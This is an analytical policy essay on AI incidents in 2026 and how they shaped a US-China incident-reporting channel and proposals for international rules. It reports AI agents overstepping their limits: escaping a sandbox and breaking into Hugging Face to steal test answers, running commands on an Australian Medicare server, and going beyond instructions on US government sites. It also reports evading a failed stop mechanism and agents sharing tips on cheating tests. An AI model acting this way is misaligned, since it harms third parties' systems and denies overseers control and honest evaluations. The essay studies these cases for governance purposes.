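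Campaigners talk mainly about the future. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that the treaty's supporters argue autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges. They also argue that governments should act before the weapons become too common to control. Even activists told ABC News that armed drones have struck targets independently only in some instances so far. The Patriot shootings are better documented than any of these, but they are an awkward example for a treaty because they involved a defensive system that most countries would want to keep, and its owner had already changed how it was used.

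Fear of how a weapon might be used can be enough to get it banned. In 1995 the members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had made much use of them and without a famous accident to prompt the ban. The Red Cross had described in detail the injuries the lasers would cause, and the United States dropped its opposition shortly before the vote. But armies could easily do without blinding lasers, and in 2026 the largest military powers did not think the same of autonomous weapons.

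## Did the AI incidents of 2026 bring about the US-China incident channel?

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. OpenAI paused training of its newest models the same day, after its systems had repeatedly done things nobody had asked them to do. The US government had already proposed the channel five days earlier, and the two presidents had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, before any of these incidents became public.

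### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models, reported that an intruder had broken into some of its systems. The intruder seemed to be an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI said the agent was its own.

In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pieced the incident together from the two companies' statements. OpenAI had been testing how well an unreleased model could attack software, with the model's safeguards switched off. The model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

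Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. OpenAI accepted responsibility only after Hugging Face had gone public, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*. OpenAI then halted development of its models for the first time that year.

### The September disclosures

On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). It also introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases.

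On 25 September OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of them. At the Department of Education, agents found credentials for accessing government data, but collected only information that was already public. Other agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

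Both agencies said they had found no damage or loss of confidential data. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, added that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

OpenAI announced the pause a few hours after disclosing the incidents. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to stop again in future. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to an event on 20 September, when an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and the mechanism for stopping it failed. The order of events had suggested instead that the government websites prompted the decision.

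None of these incidents is known to have hurt anyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the day of the pause that the Hugging Face break-in was "still the most severe event we've seen". Several other AI companies have disclosed that their models misbehaved and, in some cases, hacked websites.

These incidents can reasonably count as near misses, because they did limited harm but a similar escape could do much more. They were not false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980, when NORAD's computers gave people false information and officers decided what to do about it. OpenAI's models acted directly on other organisations' computers, without a duty officer to review the error before it took effect.

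### What Bessent proposed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident channel to Chinese officials on 20 September, during talks in New York that were mostly about trade. He suggested that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters.

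Bessent explained his reasons to reporters that evening, saying "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He added that the world's two leading AI powers should become more transparent to each other, as with any activity that crosses borders. He is not reported to have mentioned Hugging Face or any other incident.

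Bessent presented the channel as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said American export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion. China had wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than anything else, so the United States was offering to talk about AI without discussing the part China cared about most.

Bessent called the talks "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Li called them "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The Chinese government did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and the US had not made a final decision. On 21 September, Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026), in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, cited unnamed sources who said Trump would decide.

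In public, Bessent had seemed more worried about losing a race than about accidents. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI (Seth, 2026). Less than two weeks before making his proposal, he said "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). These statements are compatible with wanting a channel, because a promise to report accidents does not oblige anyone to slow down.

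### What the presidents agreed

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Their agenda included trade, AI safeguards and the war in Iran, and Xi wanted the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026).

The White House published the results on Friday in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes its two main promises on AI. The governments would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, next meeting by November, and create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term does not limit the channel to unusually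 powerful systems. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline.

China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan on Saturday in a one-page statement. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the ministry gave few details but said the two countries would also sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), the state news agency's report on the presidents' closing meeting, covered trade and the general relationship but did not mention AI.

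Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers but did not seem alarmed by them. When reporters asked about AI safety after the meeting, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said "they" wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China, and that he would keep it ahead.

The table sets the incidents beside the diplomacy.

| Date in 2026 | AI incidents | Diplomacy |
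|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to hold government talks on AI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says the agent was its own | |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more cases of concerning behaviour | |
| 20 September | A model escapes from a restricted training environment at OpenAI | Bessent proposes the incident channel |
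| 24 September | | Trump and Xi meet in Washington |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses the incidents at government websites and pauses training | The White House announces the channel |
| 10 November | | Bessent describes the planned channel in a speech |
| 18–19 November | | Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again |

### Could the incidents have prompted the proposal?

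The American negotiators almost certainly knew about the Hugging Face break-in, which had been in the news for two months. They could also have read the six new reports, which OpenAI published four days before the New York talks. They may have known about the incidents at government websites before the public did, because OpenAI warned the agencies involved, though it is unclear when.

Some of the incidents came too late to have inspired Bessent's proposal. The public learned about the government websites five days after he made it, and the escape that led to OpenAI's pause happened the same day he made it. These events could have affected only Trump's decision to approve the channel. But Trump had already met Xi by the time OpenAI made its announcement on Friday, and the White House published the fact sheet that night. He is unlikely to have changed his mind in those few hours, especially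 since he was dismissing calls for restraint.

July is a better candidate, but the two governments had already decided to discuss AI by then. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention a channel for incidents.

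So the break-in cannot explain why the United States and China were talking about AI, but it might explain why the talks produced a way to report incidents. American officials added that idea to a general plan for dialogue sometime between mid-May and 20 September. Hugging Face's report and OpenAI's admission came about halfway through that period and made AI incidents a much more obvious subject for negotiation.

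No official is known to have attributed the channel to the AI incidents of 2026. In 1998 Clinton's adviser Robert Bell did at least mention the Norwegian rocket alarm to reporters. Bessent could have cited the AI incidents in September and again on 10 November, when he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In that speech he said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

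This silence is weak evidence so soon after the event, because almost all the internal records are still closed. The historian in the earlier example starts from a probability of 0.3 that the alarm mattered. If only a random tenth of the record is open, finding no citation lowers that probability only to about 0.29.

Officials choose what to say publicly. Bessent might have mentioned Hugging Face to show that the danger was real, but he also had reasons not to. Mentioning it would have drawn attention to an American company's failure in front of Chinese negotiators, and he needed the approval of a president who thought fears about AI were exaggerated. An appeal to transparency was safer on both counts.

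### Whose agent is it?

Only OpenAI could fix the failure that let its model out of its sandbox, by pausing its work and improving its safeguards, much as NORAD fixed its own computers. An incident channel could not have prevented that failure.

For five days after Hugging Face reported the break-in, the public did not know who was responsible. If the model had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese officials might have traced the intrusion to the United States and reasonably concluded that American intelligence was behind it. They might have retaliated before OpenAI had worked out and disclosed what had happened. A quick message from Washington could have reduced that danger.

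This is closer to Senator Nunn's fear of a nuclear explosion of unknown origin than to a false alarm, and Bessent's remedy resembles Nunn's. The channel therefore addresses part of the problem the July incident revealed, although all the known victims were in the United States and China is not known to have complained.

Bessent's remark in November about a misunderstanding between "our two systems" may refer to this danger. But "systems" could also mean the two forms of government, and he could have been thinking of misunderstandings in general.

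China's apparent silence makes the origin of the channel unusual. In 1979 Moscow raised the problem of American computers, but in 2026 the United States itself proposed the notification system after incidents involving its own AI. The Americans did not have to admit any fault, since the rule would cover both sides and they named no incident. They also had more to gain from openness if they believed they knew less about Chinese AI than China knew about theirs, but Bessent did not say so.

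### Other reasons for a channel

American officials were already worried about AI cyberattacks before July. On 11 May, two days before Trump arrived in Beijing, university researchers published ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether AI agents can turn real, known software flaws into working attacks. Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed best, completing 157 tasks (about 17 percent) and 120 tasks (about 13 percent). Governments could therefore see, even before the Hugging Face break-in, that criminals or a rival state might soon use such systems.

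There is some evidence that this was the main American concern. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* reported in September that the United States planned to raise cyberattacks that use AI and the misuse of AI agents, and wanted AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. "Misuse" implies that a person is directing the agent, and nobody was in July. However, victims may at first be unable to tell a deliberate attack from an escaped model, so one channel would be useful for both. The July incident may also have made American officials take the threat of deliberate attacks more seriously.

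Parts of the US government were already working on AI accidents too. On 14 May, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, held a workshop on managing AI incidents for more than 400 people. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), they discussed attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunctions and "unintended actions". A federal directive, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, had prompted the work. There is no evidence that Bessent got his idea from NIST, but the workshop shows that officials did not need a famous accident to start thinking about incident reports.

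The frequent summits were another strong reason for the channel, because presidents who meet so often need something new to announce each time. The research institute CSIS wrote in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that the Beijing meeting was probably the first of four between Trump and Xi that year. At the state dinner there on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to Washington for 24 September. In his November speech, Bessent called the meetings "historic in their frequency", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

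The September summit produced little new on trade. The truce in the trade war was due to expire in November, and negotiators extended it by only two months. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), they postponed the main disputes, over tariffs, Chinese purchases, technology restrictions and supplies of rare earths, metals that many industries need. China was buying the promised soybeans but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods. An agreement to warn each other about AI incidents was comparatively easy because it required almost nothing of either side. Neither had to make concessions on chips or tariffs, or slow its AI development.

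China may have accepted the channel partly to protect the truce. CSIS thought in May that Beijing wanted to buy time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Agreeing to a modest American request would have helped it do both.

Chinese and American specialists had been unsure in May how much the promised dialogue would achieve. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum at Stanford University, called the promise of the new consultation channels uncertain. A more hopeful assessment from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, argued that the Beijing summit had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks. A notification system was a natural next step for governments that wanted to show progress without settling larger questions.

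The July break-in probably helped turn a vague plan for dialogue into a specific promise about incidents. The talks would very likely have gone ahead without it, and might still have produced a contact point for cyberattacks. Its influence seems similar to that of the Norwegian rocket, which made an existing idea more urgent, but the evidence is weaker because no official has confirmed the break-in's role. The incidents disclosed on 25 September almost certainly did not influence the agreement.

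### What counts as an incident?

The two governments have not said publicly what kind of incident they must report. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of "serious incidents". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

The United States probably would not have had to report any of the known incidents under these descriptions. The Hugging Face break-in affected a private company. The agents at the government websites obtained only public information. The escape on 20 September began inside OpenAI's training environment, and an official could argue that it did not threaten China. The 1971 accidents agreement leaves governments a similar loophole.

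A clearer rule might require a report whenever an AI system escapes its developer's control and could reach computers in the other country. It would have covered the July escape even though China was not the target. But it would also force each government to reveal failures at its leading laboratories, and perhaps how capable their unreleased models were. Both governments might prefer a vague threshold in a race as intense as the one Bessent describes.

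The channel also depends on companies. In July the people best placed to explain the break-in worked at OpenAI, not in the government. OpenAI would have had to notice the escape, recognise its own model and tell American officials before those officials could warn anyone in Beijing. A fast line between the two capitals would be of little use if a company took several days to notice an escape. Governments did not have this problem with the Cold War warning systems, which belonged to their armed forces.

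The two sides have not announced a deadline for sending an alert either. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models. Public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The nuclear crisis centres and the secret protocol of 1976 had settled these details for nuclear emergencies.

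The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe an alert, since a country that had launched a cyberattack could blame it on an escaped AI system. An alert would be more convincing if it included details that the receiving government could check against its own computer records, or information that helped it block the system.

### Is the channel working?

The channel was still a plan in mid-November. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish it and expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that "our interests will not always coincide", and the talks involved no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)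 still described the channel as under development.

Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue. The understanding he announced afterwards was about people's role in military decisions, a separate matter. It is unclear whether, by early December, an official in either capital could yet send an alert through the new channel.

A delay of two or three months would not mean the plan had failed. The hotline's satellite circuits took more than five years to enter service, although Washington and Moscow had a working cable in the meantime.

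## Could AI incidents lead to binding international rules?

Many people who write about AI policy expect a "warning shot" to succeed where ordinary diplomacy has failed. A warning shot is an incident bad enough to frighten governments but mild enough for the world to recover from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical one in which governments manage to delete every copy of a dangerous AI system. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to restrict the size of new training runs because each fears that the other will keep racing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the outcome as less certain and includes among its open research questions how a warning shot could lead to useful changes.

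### The case for expecting a shock to work

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give the most careful argument on this question in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They think a binding agreement is nearly impossible at present. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home, so it has no reason to accept international limits on them. China cannot accept inspectors who would see its companies' model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A crisis might change this by making inaction more damaging and weakening the people who normally block agreements.

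They name four conditions for an AI incident to lead to binding international rules. People must see the event as a shared crisis, someone must have recognised authority to respond, and an institution that can turn decisions into action must already exist. Enough governments and companies must also benefit from keeping the new rules once attention has moved on.

The precedents they cite give less reason to expect binding rules. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III standards for banks, but neither is a treaty, and Basel III has legal force only where national regulators adopt it. The WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led to stronger national cyber agencies and clearer norms. The two treaties that followed Chernobyl covered only notification and assistance, and governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994.

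The attacks of 11 September 2001, which Wilkinson and colleagues also mention, are a better precedent for a fast response. Seventeen days later, the UN Security Council ordered every country to act against the financing of terrorism. The United States and China can each veto such an order, so an AI crisis would have to alarm both. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, a discouraging indication of how large a shock might be needed.

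*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments as purely self-interested and finds that a joint halt becomes each country's best choice if losing control of AI would be harmful enough. It argues that governments and the public increasingly believe it would be.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how an incident might lead a government to prefer a joint halt to an AI race. Suppose the government gives itself an even chance of winning, values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and a joint halt at 20, and thinks that racing carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. Racing is then worth 50 minus a tenth of the harm from losing control, so the government prefers a halt only if it puts that harm above 300. If an incident convinces it that the risk is really 20 percent, the threshold falls to 150.

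But a frightening incident also shows how powerful the technology is. If the same government now values victory at 160, the threshold rises back to 300, and a halt is no more attractive than it was before the incident.

### What surveys can show

Public opinion may not be the main obstacle. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries compared packages of AI rules and generally preferred international regulation to national regulation. In the United States, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that respondents thought American dominance in AI very important and strongly disliked the idea of Chinese dominance, but still preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships oversee the technology.

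These surveys measure what people already think. There seems to be no large experiment on whether news of an AI accident makes people more willing to support an agreement. The closest study is *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, which recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many users worry about AI. About half first imagined being the US president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China.

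The scenario described a rival's success rather than an accident, and the participants made forecasts but did not say what they would support. The groups were also very small. If individual estimates typically varied by 25 percentage points, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 15 points to be fairly confident that the difference was not due to chance. Another test of a similar scenario, on 40 Americans, found no significant effect on their attitudes to cooperation.

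### How a warning can fail

Critics doubt that governments would draw the intended lesson from AI incidents. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* rejects the hope that small disasters will bring "easy, free support" for AI safety. It also contains the objection that "warning shot" is a circular term, because people define it as whatever event would convince them. After each incident, a sceptic can say that the real warning has yet to come.

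Even the people closest to an incident can explain it away. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by its agents, about three weeks before Hugging Face reported the break-in. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. A month before the alert, an internal team had noticed agents going online without permission.

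Officials may also play an incident down for good reasons. In September Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The defence minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Egypt Independent, *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*, 2026). He was probably right, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records. But the experiments on near misses suggest that an accurate report that nothing terrible happened may also reassure people about the next incident.

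Blaming one company makes an international response seem unnecessary. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, telephoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to complain, but is not known to have complained to President Trump. OpenAI apologised and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, where he described new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The Australian government set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. As at NORAD in 1980, the response so far consists of repairs and domestic rules.

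Governments may judge an incident by who caused it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that many governments quietly tolerate Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its fight against Russia. An escaped Chinese model would probably cause more outrage in Washington than an escaped American one, but it might strengthen the case for beating China more than the case for an agreement with China.

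Sometimes people may not realise that AI was involved in an incident. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI. It questions whether anyone could attribute the outbreak to AI, and adds that governments might be too busy coping with the disease to regulate AI, and development might continue at much the same pace.

Secrecy can prevent a warning from reaching anyone. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, the leading AI companies have no standard procedure for reporting serious incidents, so problems often stay inside a company until they become scandals. In early September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had used a wiki site to share tips on cheating in tests, and Fortune (2026) reported renewed scrutiny of how openly AI companies report their failures.

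An incident can also speed up a race. Many Americans saw Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, as a warning that they were falling behind. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* reports that within a year Congress had passed a law that put billions of dollars into education, and that by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Sputnik was a rival's success, so it is a poor guide to how governments would react to an accident. But an AI incident can look like both an accident and a rival's success, because a model that breaks out of its test environment has malfunctioned in a way that shows it is good at hacking.

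### Why AI incidents are easier to notice and harder to explain

AI incidents differ from missile false alarms in ways that affect what an agreement could do.

| | Missile false alarms | AI incidents like those of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can observe them? | The country's own officers. Outsiders may see its forces react | The developer, the victim and sometimes independent researchers |
| How long does discovery take? | Minutes | Days to months |
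| Can anyone establish the cause? | Often only partly | What the system did, usually. Why it did so, much less clearly |
| Do private firms hold the evidence? | Mostly no | Yes |
| Can others check compliance with a duty to report? | Hardly, because a hidden alarm leaves no trace abroad | Partly, because the victim may find traces |

The difference in the last row favours an AI agreement. A government's rival will probably never know about a false alarm the government conceals, whereas a company that conceals a break-in risks exposure by the victim or by outsiders. Hugging Face detected its intruder itself, and Transluce, the independent evaluator, found signs of agents misbehaving on other organisations' websites as early as March.

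But these advantages apply to a duty to report incidents, not to limits on training. Just Security argues that treaties are hard to sustain because nobody can credibly verify what companies say about their models' abilities, training runs or safety measures. An incident might create the political will to limit training without making those limits easier to verify.

Establishing the cause of an AI incident may be harder than it was at NORAD. A company can keep a log of every command an agent gave, which is more than NORAD had in 1979. But *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can fully analyse what went wrong inside an AI's mind, since developers grow these systems rather than design them piece by piece. An incident can be reported to a foreign government without that explanation, but promising that the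 failure will not happen again requires it.

### Proposals for incident agreements

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. If an uncrewed ship turns sharply towards a destroyer, the destroyer's captain cannot tell whether somebody ordered the manoeuvre or the software made a mistake. The uncrewed ship will follow its programming even where a human captain would see that the result was absurd. Agreed rules of behaviour would make such encounters more predictable, and regular talks would let each side raise complaints.

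This proposal keeps the features that made the naval agreement work, but it would not cover a company's model that escapes from a test, because no armed force would be operating it.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has concentrated on the channel between Washington and Beijing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a "habit of talking" before an emergency. Experience with earlier channels supports this. The nuclear crisis centres have stayed in practice by passing on routine notices, whereas India and Pakistan did not use their hotline in 2022 when an Indian missile went astray. The new channel would probably be more reliable if officials also used it for minor incidents and regular tests.

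Someone has to decide which incidents warrant a message. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado argue for thresholds that identify cases where countries need each other's help to contain the damage. They add that a threshold works only if it is clear who has the necessary data at each stage, and that it should also cover patterns of incidents. The point about patterns fits the 2026 intrusions, which each looked minor, although several together suggested a common problem.

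A shared severity scale could help. Since 1990, nuclear regulators have used one that runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl. Bank regulators go further and attach automatic consequences to scores. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that when one of the largest banks passes a threshold score, it faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Under an AI scale, an incident at one level could similarly require the company to tell its government, and an incident at the next could require the government to warn other countries. Governments would have to agree on the scale before an incident, because afterward the country responsible would argue for a low score.

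The groundwork for such a scale is at an early stage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has worked on common ways to monitor and report AI incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention and Preparedness* (2026) describes a meeting where experts discussed what governments would need to build on that work. Chatham House suggests preparing tools for particular kinds of crisis and agreeing on "red lines" that would activate them, so that a response would not have to wait for a comprehensive treaty.

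Aviation offers a model for joint investigation. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered and built the aircraft may take part. The inquiry aims to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. If an AI system broke into a foreign organization's computers, the victim's investigators would need the developer's logs, and the developer would need the victim's server records. The developer's government would probably worry about trade secrets, and if the victim were Chinese, an American company might not get permission to share anything useful.

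### A test on the Australian break-in

The 1971 accidents agreement suggests how governments might write a duty to report AI incidents. A version for AI could read:

> Each Party undertakes to notify the other immediately if it learns that an AI system developed or operated under its jurisdiction has entered, altered or disrupted computer systems in the other's territory without permission, if such an event could create a risk of conflict between the two countries.

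Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) can be used to check what would have happened if the United States and Australia had both accepted this rule before June 2026. It is based on almost 100 pages of emails and messages released in parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It had failed to get non-public data from another health agency, so it turned to the Medicare statistics service and found a way to run commands on the server. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email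 was sent.

The draft rule would not have required a report of the break-in, because it created no risk of conflict between two close allies, and the US government could truthfully have said so. The wording copied from 1971 would exclude nearly every incident between friendly countries, and a government could use it to hide many others.

Without the final condition, the rule would have covered the break-in, but the duty would have fallen on a government that might not have known about it. It is not publicly clear when OpenAI told American officials. A workable rule would therefore also have to require companies to inform their own government, say within 72 hours of recognising an incident. Both countries would need an office open day and night.

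| Stage | Actual delay | With the amended rule |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's record of it | 54 days | 54 days |
| From that record to a message to Australia | 29 days | About 3 days |
| From the message to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Perhaps 1 day |
| Total | 92 days | About 58 days |

The amended rule would have saved about five weeks, but it would not have shortened the longest delay, the 54 days before anyone noticed the incident. To shorten that delay, an agreement would have to require companies to monitor their agents while the agents are working. That would be a rule about how companies develop AI, and governments have been much less willing to accept such rules.

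Even a late warning, in mid-August, would have been useful. Services Australia could have repaired the weakness in its server, which others could also have exploited. It could have saved its records, checked them for other intruders and warned other agencies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, OpenAI's models had also accessed the websites of three other public bodies. The company told the four agencies on three different dates between 10 and 24 September. It could have covered all four with one message to a national contact point.

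The first report may also have been wrong. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc later wrote that the agent had stolen login details. Perhaps OpenAI learned more in between, or one account is mistaken. Either way, a reporting duty should require corrections, much as the code messages of 1976 included a promise of further information.

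The rule would also need a way for governments to ask each other about an incident. If Services Australia had spotted the intruding agent in June, it might have wanted to know whether the agent was American. A request for clarification like the one in the 1976 protocol would have required American officials to ask every large AI company, and OpenAI took weeks to find the answer in its own records.

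Such a request would be more urgent between the United States and China, and the answer would be harder to believe. American officials might also hesitate to report a break-in at a Chinese ministry, because an honest report would reveal to Beijing a weakness that American intelligence agencies would rather keep for themselves.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI called the break-in "a new kind of cyber incident" and promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such cases. A taskforce of outside experts is due to propose reporting rules by the end of the year. If other countries copied these rules, they could become common practice, but they would bind other governments only through an agreement between states.

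### Restraint without an incident

Some campaigners want international rules before an accident happens. More than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which its supporters presented at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, it asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban a few uses and abilities of AI. In early December there was little sign that governments would meet the deadline. They have acted without a famous accident before, as when they banned blinding lasers in 1995.

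A company can act faster than governments can agree on rules. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, but the summer's break-ins may still have influenced it, since they had made the risks more obvious to the whole industry. Anthropic can end the delay at any time, and it does not bind competitors in the United States or China.
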